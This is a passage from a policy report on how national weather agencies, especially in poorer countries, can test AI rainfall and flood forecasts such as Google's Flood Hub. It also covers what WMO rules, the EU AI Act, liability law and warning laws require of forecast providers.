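The researchers tested Google's and ECMWF's models as outsiders, but they built the combined forecast and scored it themselves. An independent group could now check it, because the researchers posted the forecasts on a public archive as they produced them and planned to do the same in 2026. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The same gauges and dates would make a good test of that model.

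### Rivers treated as if they had no gauge

Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have a gauge that measures their flow. To estimate how well a model works in the others, a provider can leave some gauges out of the training data and then compare the model's forecasts with the flows those gauges measured. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for an earlier version of Google's flood model. That model estimates daily flow without river readings, using the past year's weather, a seven-day weather forecast and facts about the basin such as its area and elevation.

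The team divided 5,680 gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until it had tested the model on every group. It also left a year between training and test dates. For floods of a size that occurs every two years on average, the model did better than the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which ECMWF runs for the EU, at 70% of gauges. GloFAS had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on some of the same gauges.

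Hiding gauges at random is a fairly easy test, because another gauge on the same river may remain in the training data. Nearing and colleagues also ran harder tests that hid whole river systems, climate zones and continents. Their main results come from the random test, but an agency whose country shares no river data should ask for the results of the harder ones. Even the harder tests can't fully represent ungauged rivers. Richer countries publish far more river data, so most of the hidden gauges are probably in places unlike the poorest countries.

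The scores also depend on what counts as a correct flood forecast. Nearing and colleagues calculated separate flood thresholds for the model and the real river, and counted a forecast as correct if both crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. Suppose a river's two-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres a second, and the model's flows are always 30% too low, so its two-year flood is 700. If the river reaches 1,100 and the model gives 770, the forecast counts as correct.

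Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model against thresholds from real measurements, under which the same forecast would be a miss. They also required the model to predict the flood on the right day. For five-year floods, the same-day rule alone cut the typical *F1 score* from about 0.42 to under 0.20. This score combines the share of floods that the model caught with the share of its flood forecasts that were right, and a perfect score is 1. When they pooled 50-year floods from all basins, the model caught fewer than 5% of them, and only 2% of its forecasts of such floods were right.

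The right choice of threshold depends on the user. An agency can use a model that is always 30% too low to find out whether a river will be unusually high, but an engineer can't use it to find out whether the water will top an embankment built for 1,000 cubic metres a second, at least until someone measures the error with a gauge. The same-day rule suits a steep stream that floods and drains within hours, but is harsh for a large river that stays high for weeks. With daily data, a flood forecast for just before midnight that arrives just after it counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

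Li and colleagues conclude that Google's system risks misinforming people who rely on it to decide whether to evacuate. Their results are a good reason not to base evacuations for very rare floods on that version of the model alone. The results are weaker evidence for choosing another global system, because GloFAS's scores also fell under the stricter rules. The dispute was possible only because Google had published the model's past output. An agency with its own flood thresholds could rescore that output for its rivers in the same way.

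### Google's flood forecasts today

Google's Flood Hub covers 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live, according to *Ask a Scientist*, an interview on Google's blog (Hunt, 2026). It forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub* explains that the map hides river points by default if they lack the data Google requires for evaluation. An agency that turns these points on should mark them as untested on its own maps, because a district officer would otherwise see the same coloured pins for tested and untested points.

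Two outside comparisons suggest that Google's flood model is competitive with others. In one, *AIFL* (2026) compares ECMWF's own AI flood model, AIFL, with published output from Google's model at 1,218 stations. Google's model did better at 57% of them and AIFL at 43%, so the choice of model for one river depends on local results. The overall result is more convincing because it favours Google's model over ECMWF's own.

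The other comparison is closer to what a small agency needs. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested both systems in Mali against river measurements, disaster databases and newspaper reports of floods. It counted hits and false alarms for the districts where aid agencies would act. In places that flood often, the two systems did about equally well, and their forecasts seemed good enough to act on more than four days ahead. Poor damage records limited the test.

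News reports can partly make up for missing gauges. For its flash-flood model, Google used AI to extract 2.6 million floods from news articles. In manual checks, 60% of the extracted floods had exactly the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough for practical use, according to heise online's *Groundsource*. This record is better for finding floods that a forecast missed than for counting false alarms, because a flood in a remote district may have gone unreported.

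Aid groups already use the forecasts to decide when to pay people. The charity GiveDirectly sent cash to families in Kogi, Nigeria, before a flood in 2025. Hunt reports that incomes more than doubled, food insecurity fell by 90%, and 93% of recipients felt better prepared for future floods. These figures are little evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because cash would probably help poor families even if no flood came. To judge the forecast, GiveDirectly would have to count how often it paid and no flood followed, and how often a flood came when it had not paid.

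Sending cash is a sensible first use for a forecast that nobody has tested locally. After a false alarm, a family still has the money, whereas evacuating would have lost them days of work. The main harm is that the money isn't available for someone else. In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly used Flood Hub to choose smaller areas than the usual whole districts, according to Diaz and Royz. Targeting smaller areas sends less money to the wrong places when the forecast is right, but the forecast has to be right about where the water will go.

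### When skill carries over to an ungauged river

Results from the latest version of Google's model show how much a local gauge can matter. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 1,223 river basins. In basins with gauges, its forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the old version's same-day estimates, but in basins treated as ungauged, the gain was only one day. The paper's measure of skill has the same form as the earlier formula for temperature, with the river's average flow as the baseline, so it mostly reflects ordinary flow rather than floods.

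An agency should therefore not assume that an improvement on measured rivers applies to its unmeasured ones. Installing a gauge on an important river and letting the provider train on its readings might improve forecasts more than the next version of the model would.

Skill is more likely to carry over when the hidden gauges resemble the river in question. Nearing and colleagues found that the older model generally did better in small basins than in large ones, and that arid basins were harder than humid ones. Using only a basin's characteristics, they also predicted whether the model would do better or worse than average there, and were right about 73% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so such a prediction can help an agency decide which rivers to check first but can't replace the check. Predicting which of two models would do better was much harder, and their predictions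 wrongly favored the AI model in 70% of the cases where GloFAS was better.

Results from free-flowing rivers are also a poor guide to a model's accuracy below a dam, because a model that calculates flow from rain and terrain can't predict when an operator will open the gates.

An agency can also test rainfall forecasts by withholding data from some of its stations. With ten stations, an analyst can fit a correction on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each station has been the test station once. The results show roughly how well the correction works in places without a gauge, as long as those places are similar to the stations. If all ten stations are at airports on the coast, the results give little evidence of how well the correction works in the highlands.

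### Running two systems side by side

Hindcasts can't show whether the data will arrive on time, whether the computer will keep working, or whether anyone chose the cases after seeing the result. To find out, an agency can run the new system alongside the old one, as Malawi is doing, and save both forecasts before the weather happens.

An agency can learn more from a short trial by comparing the systems on the same days. Suppose that over a 120-day rainy season, two systems agree on 100 days about whether a town will get more than 20 mm of rain. Only the other 20 days help determine which is more accurate. If the new system is right on 14 of them, it is probably better, but the evidence is modest. If the systems were equally good, the new one would still be right on at least 14 of the 20 days about one time in 17. In one season, an agency can therefore detect a large difference in how well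 the systems forecast ordinary rain, but not in how well they forecast floods, for the sample-size reasons given earlier.

The archive should also record forecasts that never arrived. If a power cut stopped the old system during the worst storm of the season, leaving that day out of the comparison would hide the system's main weakness. Someone outside the agency and the provider should keep a dated copy, so that neither can later replace a bad forecast with a better one. The Indian team did this at little cost with a public archive, which includes some forecasts that never went to farmers.

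Missing archives have limited even well-funded tests. Nearing and colleagues could compare Google's forecasts only with GloFAS's same-day estimates, because past forecasts from the current version of GloFAS did not cover the full year. They call archiving an important first step for any forecasting agency.

The main danger of a parallel run is that it can go on indefinitely. An agency can spend years comparing two systems while its forecasters quietly start using the one whose maps look better. The agency should decide before the trial how long it will last and what result would justify switching systems.

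### Shared tests and training

Each agency could repeat these tests alone, but most of the work is the same everywhere. A regional centre can download the forecasts once, extract the values for each member's stations and calculate the scores. The members need to send only their readings. If an agency doesn't want to share its data, the centre can send it the forecasts and a program that sends back only the scores.

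According to Jean and colleagues, WMO's expert groups are developing common measures for comparing AI and physics-based models through the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. A second project compares AI forecasts for the next few hours and looks for ways to pass the methods on to developing countries. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, an open contest for AI forecasts from a few weeks to a few months ahead, scores every entry in the same way.

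A contest makes it hard for a provider to pick a flattering measure or region. But the model with the best average wins, and that average may hide poor results in a small country. A provider can also enter one version of its model and install another. These contests would be more useful to agencies if the organisers published scores by country and required entrants to name the exact version of their model. Jean and colleagues say two questions are still open, namely how few observations a detailed local AI system needs and when a model that works in one region will also work in another.

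Training programmes are starting to equip agencies to take part in testing. A course led by the University of Chicago and a university in Abu Dhabi taught AI forecasting, including verification, to staff from Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, and the organisers plan to add 25 more countries. Each participant took home a laptop with several graphics chips. It could run hindcasts with several of the models in the Indian test, so it may be as useful for checking other people's forecasts as for making new ones.

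ECMWF's *Strengthening Early Warning in Africa (SEWA)* (2025) describes a four-year, EU-funded programme that began in January 2025. The programme works with Africa's regional climate centres and trains people who will then train others. Its benefits could last longer than those of a single course, because an agency that sends one analyst abroad loses the skill if that person leaves for a better-paid job.

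### Checking for changes after launch

A test result applies only to the version tested. Between versions of its flood model, Google added an AI weather model as an input, raised the number of training gauges from 5,680 to nearly 16,000, and changed how it evaluates ungauged rivers, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. The changes probably improved most forecasts, but a district officer who had learned to discount the old model's alerts for one river would have had to learn again how much to trust them.

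Forecasts can also change because their inputs change, even if the provider changes nothing. The latest flood model uses GraphCast's and ECMWF's weather forecasts, NASA's satellite rainfall estimates and an American rainfall dataset based on gauges, according to PreventionWeb. A new version of any of these could change the flood forecasts, as could a change in the observing network, such as the loss of a region's only weather balloons.

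An agency can spot some of these changes with a thermometer. Suppose a model's temperature error at a station typically varies by about 2°C from day to day. The average error over 30 days is then uncertain by about

2 / √30 ≈ 0.4°C

if the days are independent. A new constant error of 1°C would therefore show up within a month or two. If two models shift at the same station, the thermometer is the likely culprit. If they both shift at every station, something in their shared starting data has probably changed, and if only one of them shifts, its provider should explain why. Heavy rain is too rare for this method, so a model could become worse at forecasting storms for years before anyone noticed.

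The provider can do better by rerunning a fixed set of past cases with each new version before it goes live. The set should include ordinary days as well as the worst storms, and the agency should see the results from both the old and new versions. Web searches found no public description of how Google tells agencies about changes to its flood model. Google has published the software behind the model so that weather services can run it with their own data. A service that runs its own copy can keep using an old version until it has checked the new one, though it can't stop the input data from changing.

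### A protocol for ten stations and two analysts

The following plan would suit an agency that wants to test a new rainfall forecast. Each step is based on either evidence from a real system or judgement.

| Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose one decision and the rainfall that triggers it | Agency, with the people who will act | Evidence: different users did best with different models |
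| 2. Calculate climatology for each station and date, updated with what people already know | One analyst | Evidence: in India, AI models that beat ordinary climatology often failed against the updated one |
| 3. Get daily hindcasts for whole rainy seasons from the exact version on offer | Provider | Evidence: the Indian test |
| 4. Score them at the ten stations, fitting any correction on nine and testing on the tenth | Regional centre or university | Evidence for hiding stations; judgement that ten are enough |
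| 5. Agree in advance what result would justify using the system | Agency and provider | Judgement |
| 6. Run both systems for one rainy season and save every forecast before the event | Both analysts | Evidence for saving forecasts first; judgement on the length |
| 7. Check average errors monthly, and rerun old cases before each new version | One analyst and the provider | Judgement |

Step 3 requires little data if the provider extracts the values for the stations instead of sending global maps. Seven-day forecasts from a 50-run ensemble, for ten stations and 20 rainy seasons of 150 days, come to about 10 million rainfall figures, or roughly 40 megabytes. An agency can download that even over a slow connection.

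The same 20 seasons give 30,000 station readings to compare with the forecasts. If one reading in 100 is above 50 mm, about 300 of them are cases of heavy rain. The single season of parallel running gives only 15 cases, from perhaps five storms. The agency therefore has to judge heavy-rain forecasts mainly from the hindcasts, and the parallel run mainly shows whether the system works from day to day. If an AI model trained on most of those 20 years, the agency should separately examine the years it did not train on and any records from before 1979.

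For step 5, the agency could reasonably use the new system for ordinary rain if it beats both climatology and the old system at eight of the ten stations. For severe weather, it could keep the old system as the main guide and treat an alert from the new one as a reason to look at satellite images and call the regional centre. No study has tested this rule. It is more cautious about severe weather because the agency will have far more evidence about showers than about floods.

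If two analysts can't manage the whole plan, they should keep steps 1 and 6 and ask others to do the rest. A university can produce hindcasts and scores years later, but nobody can recover a missed rain gauge reading or a forecast the agency didn't save.

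## What existing rules require of providers

The test plan above works only if the provider agrees to supply hindcasts from the exact version it is offering. A case where things go wrong is the easiest way to see whether any rule requires the provider to help. Suppose an AI model built abroad forecasts 20 mm of rain for a valley. The national agency has no record of how the model has performed there and issues no warning. A storm brings 150 mm, and the flood kills 30 people.

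| Rules | Who has duties | Main duty in this case | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMO's technical regulations | Member states and the forecasting centres they put forward | Score forecasts in a standard way and explain their limitations | WMO's members, by reconsidering a centre's status |
| EU AI Act | Mostly those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | Probably none, because weather warnings are not on the high-risk list | European authorities |
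| Liability law | Depends on the defendant, the contract and the country | Pay compensation if a court finds fault or a defect | Victims and their families, in court |
| National weather law | Anyone who issues warnings in the country | Leave severe-weather warnings to the official agency | National prosecutors |

### WMO's rules for forecasting centres

WMO's Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS) is a network of forecasting centres that supply each other and national agencies with forecasts. The *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023) sets out the centres' duties and separates what they "shall" do from what they "should" do.

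If the provider in the test case is a designated centre, it must monitor the accuracy of its forecasts by objective verification. It must also publish a description of its system, explain the strengths and limitations of its forecasts, and update both after every significant change. It must keep an archive and be able to rerun past forecasts. Centres that run global models must also send standard scores to a lead centre. According to ECMWF, this allows consistent comparisons between centres.

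After the flood, the agency could look up whether the centre had disclosed that its model underestimates heavy rain. Rerunning the forecast could show whether the model failed or the agency received a faulty file. The rules require centres to be able to do reruns so that they can improve their own work, but the agency has no stated right to request one.

The mandatory scores also cover areas far larger than a valley. For forecasts of the upper air, the standard regions include North America, Asia, and Europe with North Africa, but sub-Saharan Africa has no region of its own and falls mostly within a tropical band that circles the globe. WMO recommends, but does not require, that centres receiving the forecasts verify them over their own areas and send the results back. Few of the agencies that the Alliance for Hydromet Development reviewed could have done this.

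A centre that falls short of the minimum requirements must report itself to WMO's secretariat. If the matter reaches WMO's Congress or Executive Council, that body must reconsider the centre's designation. The *Manual*'s general rules provide for no fines or compensation for anyone harmed. Missing a deadly storm isn't a breach in itself, because a centre meets its verification duty by calculating and sharing its scores, even if they are poor.

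### Whether WMO's rules cover companies

WMO's members, which are states and territories, operate the centres that make up WIPPS. A request for designation must come from a country's permanent representative to WMO, usually the head of its weather service. For international organisations, the president of a WMO regional association can also make the request. A company can't apply on its own, so it can supply an agency with forecasts without taking on any of the duties above.

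State providers don't always have these obligations either. China's weather service runs a World Meteorological Centre in Beijing, at the top level of the network, but it is unclear whether MAZU's forecasts count as that centre's products. If they do, the lack of published scores for Djibouti would be easier to challenge.

WMO discussed closer cooperation with companies and universities in June 2025. According to WMO's *Highlights of OCP-6 on AI* (2025), companies would have to make commitments on transparency and sustainability before contributing to WIPPS. Companies wanted to show that their systems work while protecting their investment. A company can meet much of the need for transparency without revealing its model's weights, because an agency mainly needs past forecasts for its own stations and notice of new versions. In October 2025, Jean and colleagues wrote that WMO was still exploring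 how such contributions would work, and that a new advisory group would examine whether the existing framework for physics-based forecasts was sufficient for AI.

That month WMO's Congress adopted two resolutions on AI, numbers 3 and 4 (WMO, *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions*, 2025). Resolution 3 starts work on a new WIPPS strategy that includes AI. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) reports that the resolution cites "considerable challenges" in using AI to forecast dangerous local weather, and that these must be "addressed, tested, and demonstrated for operational use". This comes close to requiring a test before use, but WMO's account gives no pass mark and doesn't name anyone to run the test.

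Resolution 4 appeals to governments, companies and universities to work together. The draft that WMO (2025) sent to members in July 2025 used the verbs "call for" and "urge". It urged companies to share models and data openly, support training in poor countries and respect national laws on warnings. It did not require anyone to verify forecasts, and it set no penalties. The final version, which WMO (2025) published in November, kept the emphasis on openness and on national agencies as the official voice.

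More detailed guidance is still to come. In June 2025, the Executive Council planned technical guidelines on AI in WIPPS, according to WMO (2025) in *WMO faces the future, with action plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The Joint Advisory Group on AI first met in January 2026 and asked WMO's secretariat to explore ways of working with the private sector. The group monitors, coordinates and advises, according to Bouchet (2026) in *Update on WMO AI Activities and Capacity Development Actions*, so it can't license or withdraw a model. Its members include Mtilatila from Malawi and Stephanie Landman from the South African Weather Service, so agencies that receive AI forecasts can influence its advice.

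The Executive Council met again in June 2026. *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026), which summarises its decisions for foreign ministers, mentions no rule on AI. The Council also agreed to postpone some of WMO's work because WMO was short of cash, which WMO (2026) attributes to late payments by members. Either the Council, which next meets in March 2027, or Congress, which meets that June, could change the *Manual*. The Council approved the last amendments in 2024.

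For now, WMO's position puts the burden of evaluating AI forecasts on the recipient. Its overview, *Artificial intelligence*, calls rigorous verification "essential before AI products can be used operationally" and acknowledges that AI models may do worse where observations are sparse. It also makes human experts responsible for evaluating the output. In the test case, those experts were the agency's own forecasters, who had no means of doing so.

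### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and weather forecasts and public warnings are not among them. The closest entries cover safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They also cover systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise emergency calls. A flood forecast that automatically controlled a water company's reservoir might therefore be high-risk, but a rainfall map that a forecaster studies before deciding whether to issue a warning probably isn't.

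The high-risk duties would suit the test case well. Article 10 requires a provider to use data that take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. Articles 13 and 15 require it to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A provider with no evidence from the tropics would struggle to meet these duties if it sold its system as a tropical rainfall forecast.

Article 14 addresses automation bias directly by requiring the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The awareness requirement is probably the weakest of these, because the training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce errors of omission, the kind the agency made in the test case. Accuracy figures for heavy rain would have given the agency's forecasters a better reason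 to open the satellite images.

Even if the EU added weather warnings to the list, many exports would fall outside the Act. Article 2 covers providers that put systems on the EU market or into service there, organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign organisations whose systems' output is used in the EU. A French company that sells a forecasting system only to Malawi's weather agency, which runs it there, fits none of these categories. If the company instead ran the model in France and sent Malawi the same forecasts, it would probably be covered as a user of AI in the EU.

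A system sold in both the EU and Malawi would have to meet the European rules for its European customers, and the agency in Malawi could ask for the documents those rules require. The accuracy figures in them might cover only Europe. Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it happened, so this duty would not cover a flood in Malawi.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas listed there. The Commission could perhaps argue that flood warnings belong under critical infrastructure. Extending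 the Act to exports would take new legislation.

### Suing the provider

Many AI weather models come with a licence that rules out legal claims by the user, so an agency that downloads one accepts the risk of its errors. ECMWF publishes the weights of its AIFS model under a Creative Commons licence that offers them "as-is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Google released GraphCast's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it.

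A family in the valley never accepted the licence, so its terms may not stop the family from suing. In countries whose law derives from England's, including Malawi, the family would usually have to prove negligence by showing that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty, and so caused the death.

A provider that tunes a model for the country, installs it and trains the forecasters has a closer connection to any one valley than a developer that publishes a model for the whole world, so the provider that helps most may also run the greatest legal risk. Carelessness is also hard to prove, because every model misses some storms. The family's best evidence would show that the provider knew its model underestimated heavy rain and didn't tell the agency. An agency with no archive of forecasts could do little to help prove this.

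Proving the cause may be harder still. Suppose a better forecast would have given a 70% chance that the agency issued a warning, the warning would have had a 70% chance of reaching the valley in time, and each person would then have had a 70% chance of leaving. The chance that a particular victim would have survived is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Courts in these countries normally require proof that the alleged cause was more likely than not, so the family would lose. Every other family in the valley would lose too, although about ten of the 30 people would probably have lived.

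If the provider is a foreign weather service, *state immunity* may end the case before the court considers any of these issues. Courts in one country generally can't judge another state's public acts. A 2004 UN convention, which few countries have ratified, makes an exception for deaths and injuries, but only if the act took place at least partly in the country where the family sues and the person responsible was there at the time. The exception might cover an engineer's mistake in setting up the model at the agency's office, but it wouldn't cover an adjustment the engineer made from Oslo or Shanghai.

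The family could sue in the provider's home courts, but governments limit claims there too. The United States excludes claims against its government that arise in a foreign country, and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) its Supreme Court applied this to injuries suffered abroad even if the mistake happened in America. American families also lost in *Brown v. United States* (1986), a case about fishermen who drowned in a storm off New England. The weather service had failed to forecast the storm while one of its buoys was not reporting the wind properly. The families won at trial, but the appeal court reversed the decision because it regarded the upkeep of the buoy as a policy choice, and American law protects the government from claims over such choices.

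The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes several of these obstacles. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Contracts can't exclude this liability, so an "as-is" clause would be no defence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would help people who have no record of a model's past forecasts.

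The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. ECMWF could probably rely on this exception for a model it gives away. But a company that built a paid service on the same model would be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own additions.

A second limit is that the directive covers software but not information. In *KRONE-Verlag*, decided in 2021, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company that sends an agency a rainfall map could argue that the map is information too. The argument would be weaker for a program that the agency installs and runs.

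Few families in poor countries will get far enough to test these points in court. They could sue a European company in its home country, but under the EU's Rome II regulation the court would normally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. For a flood in Malawi, that would be Malawian law, so the family would not have the directive's help with evidence. The agency could do better by negotiating a contract before it adopts the system. A contract can oblige the provider to supply hindcasts, announce new versions and disclose known faults, and the agency can enforce those promises without waiting for a disaster.

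### National laws on who may warn

Many countries reserve severe-weather warnings for their own weather agency, so that people don't receive conflicting instructions in an emergency. The South African Weather Service Act of 2001 makes the national service the "single authoritative voice" for these warnings. An amendment passed in 2013 makes it an offence to publish a severe-weather warning without the service's written permission. A first conviction can bring a fine of up to 5 million rand or up to five years in prison, and both maximums double for a second conviction.

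A law like this regulates who issues warnings, not the quality of the forecasts behind them. A foreign company could be committing a crime if it sent its own flood alert to people in the valley, but would not be if it gave the agency a badly wrong forecast. It is also unclear what counts as a warning. A court could treat the flood advice from Cape Town's WhatsApp service, for example, as either a personal answer or a public warning.

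The exclusive right can do harm when the official agency is wrong. If a company's model had forecast the 150 mm correctly, the threat of prison could have discouraged the company from telling anyone in the valley. A better law would give the company a quick way to alert the agency's forecaster on duty and require the agency to record what it did with the alert.

WMO's new rules support the call by Mtilatila and Skålin to limit competing sources of warnings in Malawi. Resolution 1 of the 2025 Congress added a section on early warning services to WMO's technical regulations, and Saulo (2026) told members in July that the text was available. According to a letter the next month (WMO, 2026), each member must set up warning services, designate the bodies that officially provide them, and define their responsibilities. An international register lists these bodies, and each has an identifier for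 its digital alerts, so a phone network or an app can tell an official flood warning from a company's.

In the test case, the register would show the agency as the body responsible for warning the valley but would not mention the company that made the forecast. WMO's talks with industry also raised the harder problem that an AI system can now handle every step from the forecast to the advice people receive. WMO notes that such a system may conflict with the principle of a single official voice. An agency that posts a machine's text under its own name formally satisfies the principle, even if nobody there has checked the forecast.

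Exclusive rights do give a small agency some bargaining power. A company needs the agency's permission to send alerts to the public, and the agency could grant permission on condition that the company saves every alert and publishes its hits, misses and false alarms for the country. This wouldn't work on a company that only supplies the agency, or on one with no staff or assets within reach of the country's courts.

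### How countries that cannot test medicines manage

Many countries also lack the laboratories and specialists to assess a new medicine. Since 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed medicines for them through a programme called *prequalification*, which began with drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. To apply, a manufacturer submits data on its product's quality, safety and effectiveness. WHO reviews the data and inspects the factory, and often the organisation that ran the trials. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list. The manufacturer must then report changes in how it makes the product, and WHO can suspend the product or remove it from the list.

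The list influences manufacturers because large buyers use it. UN agencies and the Global Fund, which finances treatment for the same three diseases, generally buy only medicines that WHO or a trusted regulator has approved, so a manufacturer that refuses an inspection can lose much of its market.

National medicines regulators can also use each other's work, a practice called *reliance*. Under one WHO procedure, a country's regulator receives the full assessment reports for a prequalified medicine and aims to decide within 90 days whether to approve it. The regulator remains responsible for that decision. The EU's medicines agency also assesses some products meant for use outside the EU. In 2018 it gave a favourable opinion on fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, which occurs in sub-Saharan Africa. The AI Act has no equivalent assessment for exported systems.

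Much of this could carry over to forecasts. One competent body could examine a model's documentation, rerun its hindcasts and share a full report with dozens of agencies. The rule on reporting changes would suit AI models, which providers update often. WMO's lead centres already collect comparable scores from designated centres, so the body could build on their work.

The main difference between medicines and forecasts is that a pill usually works much the same in Lilongwe as in London, while a forecast can be good on a coast and poor in the hills behind it. Some medicines do vary in effectiveness by place. *Effect of Human Rotavirus Vaccine on Severe Diarrhea in African Infants* (Madhi, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2010) found that the vaccine prevented 77% of severe cases in South Africa but only 49% in Malawi. The vaccine was still well worth giving in Malawi, where the disease was common,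 but only a local trial could show how much protection to expect.

That trial enrolled almost 5,000 infants. No valley has nearly that many floods, so a central body would have to pool cases from many places, with the drawbacks described earlier. A laboratory can also test a batch of pills before anyone takes them, but nobody can score a forecast until the weather has happened.

Buyers also have less influence over forecasts. Agencies get many AI forecasts free, as downloads or gifts, so a provider that stayed off an approved list might lose no sales. The list would matter more for systems that development banks and climate funds pay for, because these funders could refuse to pay for a system without a published assessment.

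A weather version of prequalification would therefore work better as a check on the provider's evidence and conduct than as a guarantee of accuracy. Assessors could confirm that a provider has hindcasts for whole rainy seasons, discloses known faults and tells agencies about new versions before releasing them.

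## The arguments over what providers owe

A provider can follow every rule that applies to it and still leave an agency with no idea how well its forecasts work locally. The argument that providers owe such agencies more combines older ideas from philosophy and economics:

1. The agency has to rely on the provider's forecast.
2. The agency cannot detect the errors that matter most.
3. The provider can detect or reduce those errors at modest cost.
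4. Anyone who can cheaply protect people who depend on them, and who cannot protect themselves, ought to do so.
5. The provider therefore owes this agency more than it would owe a customer that can check the forecasts itself.

The principle about protecting dependent people is a moral claim. The other premises are factual claims that hold for only some agencies and providers.

### Relying on someone else's evidence

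Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having studied the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can be rational if the believers have good reason to think that someone else has done the research. Often the believers could not do the research themselves, or even follow it, and would make worse judgements if they insisted on thinking for themselves. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

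Hardwig's reasoning justifies a forecaster's reliance on a foreign model only if the expert has done the research. ECMWF has plenty of evidence about how its models perform over Europe. But if nobody has compared a model's forecasts with the rain in a particular Malawian valley, the agency has no expert evidence about that valley to defer to. This is the best argument for requiring providers to disclose where they haven't tested a model.

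Unlike laypeople, forecasters understand verification and know their own country's weather, and most can get a second forecast free from another centre. An agency may have to rely on some outside forecast, but it rarely has to rely on one particular provider. This weakens the case for demanding much from a centre that merely publishes its maps, though the case is stronger for a provider whose system has replaced the alternatives. A second forecast is also less helpful than it seems if nobody has tested it locally either. Hardwig similarly argues that asking one expert to vouch for another refines a person's dependence on experts but does not end it.

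Hardwig adds that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or hides mistakes. Experts need to worry less about each other's motives because they can test each other's claims. An agency that can't test a forecast has to look more closely at the provider's interests and candour. MET Norway's public slides about its model's faults in Malawi are a reason to trust it as a provider.

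### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for *credence goods*, products whose quality buyers cannot properly judge even after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. A driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether the mechanic had to replace three parts or only one. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts credence goods with wine, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it.

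An agency with a working gauge can roughly judge forecasts of ordinary rain within a season. Forecasts of rare floods are harder to judge, because a forecaster could retire before seeing enough floods. The claim that an agency can't detect errors is therefore much stronger for floods than for ordinary rain.

Reputation and competition might be expected to keep quality up without any special duties. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 936 people, who played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive service, but only the seller knew which. The researchers varied four conditions:

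- whether sellers had to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem, which they called *liability*
- whether buyers could see which service they had received, which they called *verifiability*
- whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds
- whether buyers could choose between sellers

Liability made the market work much better. Verifiability had at most a minor effect, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but sellers who weren't liable often still provided too little.

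An agency that knows which version of a model it has, but not whether that version suits its climate, is much like the buyers in the experiment who could see what they had received. Their results suggest that telling the agency the version number would do little by itself. The experiment's liability rule made inadequate service impossible, but no rule can do that for forecasts, because even good models miss storms. The nearest equivalent is a minimum standard. For example, a donor could withhold the final payment until the model beats climatology in local hindcasts.

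Compensation after a disaster is a weaker substitute. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites earlier work showing that liability can achieve less when claimants can reach fewer assets. The small lab behind South Africa's WhatsApp service, for example, probably couldn't compensate a flooded town.

Credence-goods theory also fits forecasting imperfectly because it assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A weather service that gives away a model may have no wish to deceive anyone and may know as little as the agency does about how the model performs in the agency's area. But a provider can benefit from not testing the model locally, because it can keep quoting global averages and avoid the risk of having to publish bad results. A duty to test locally would remove this advantage.

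### What checking costs the provider

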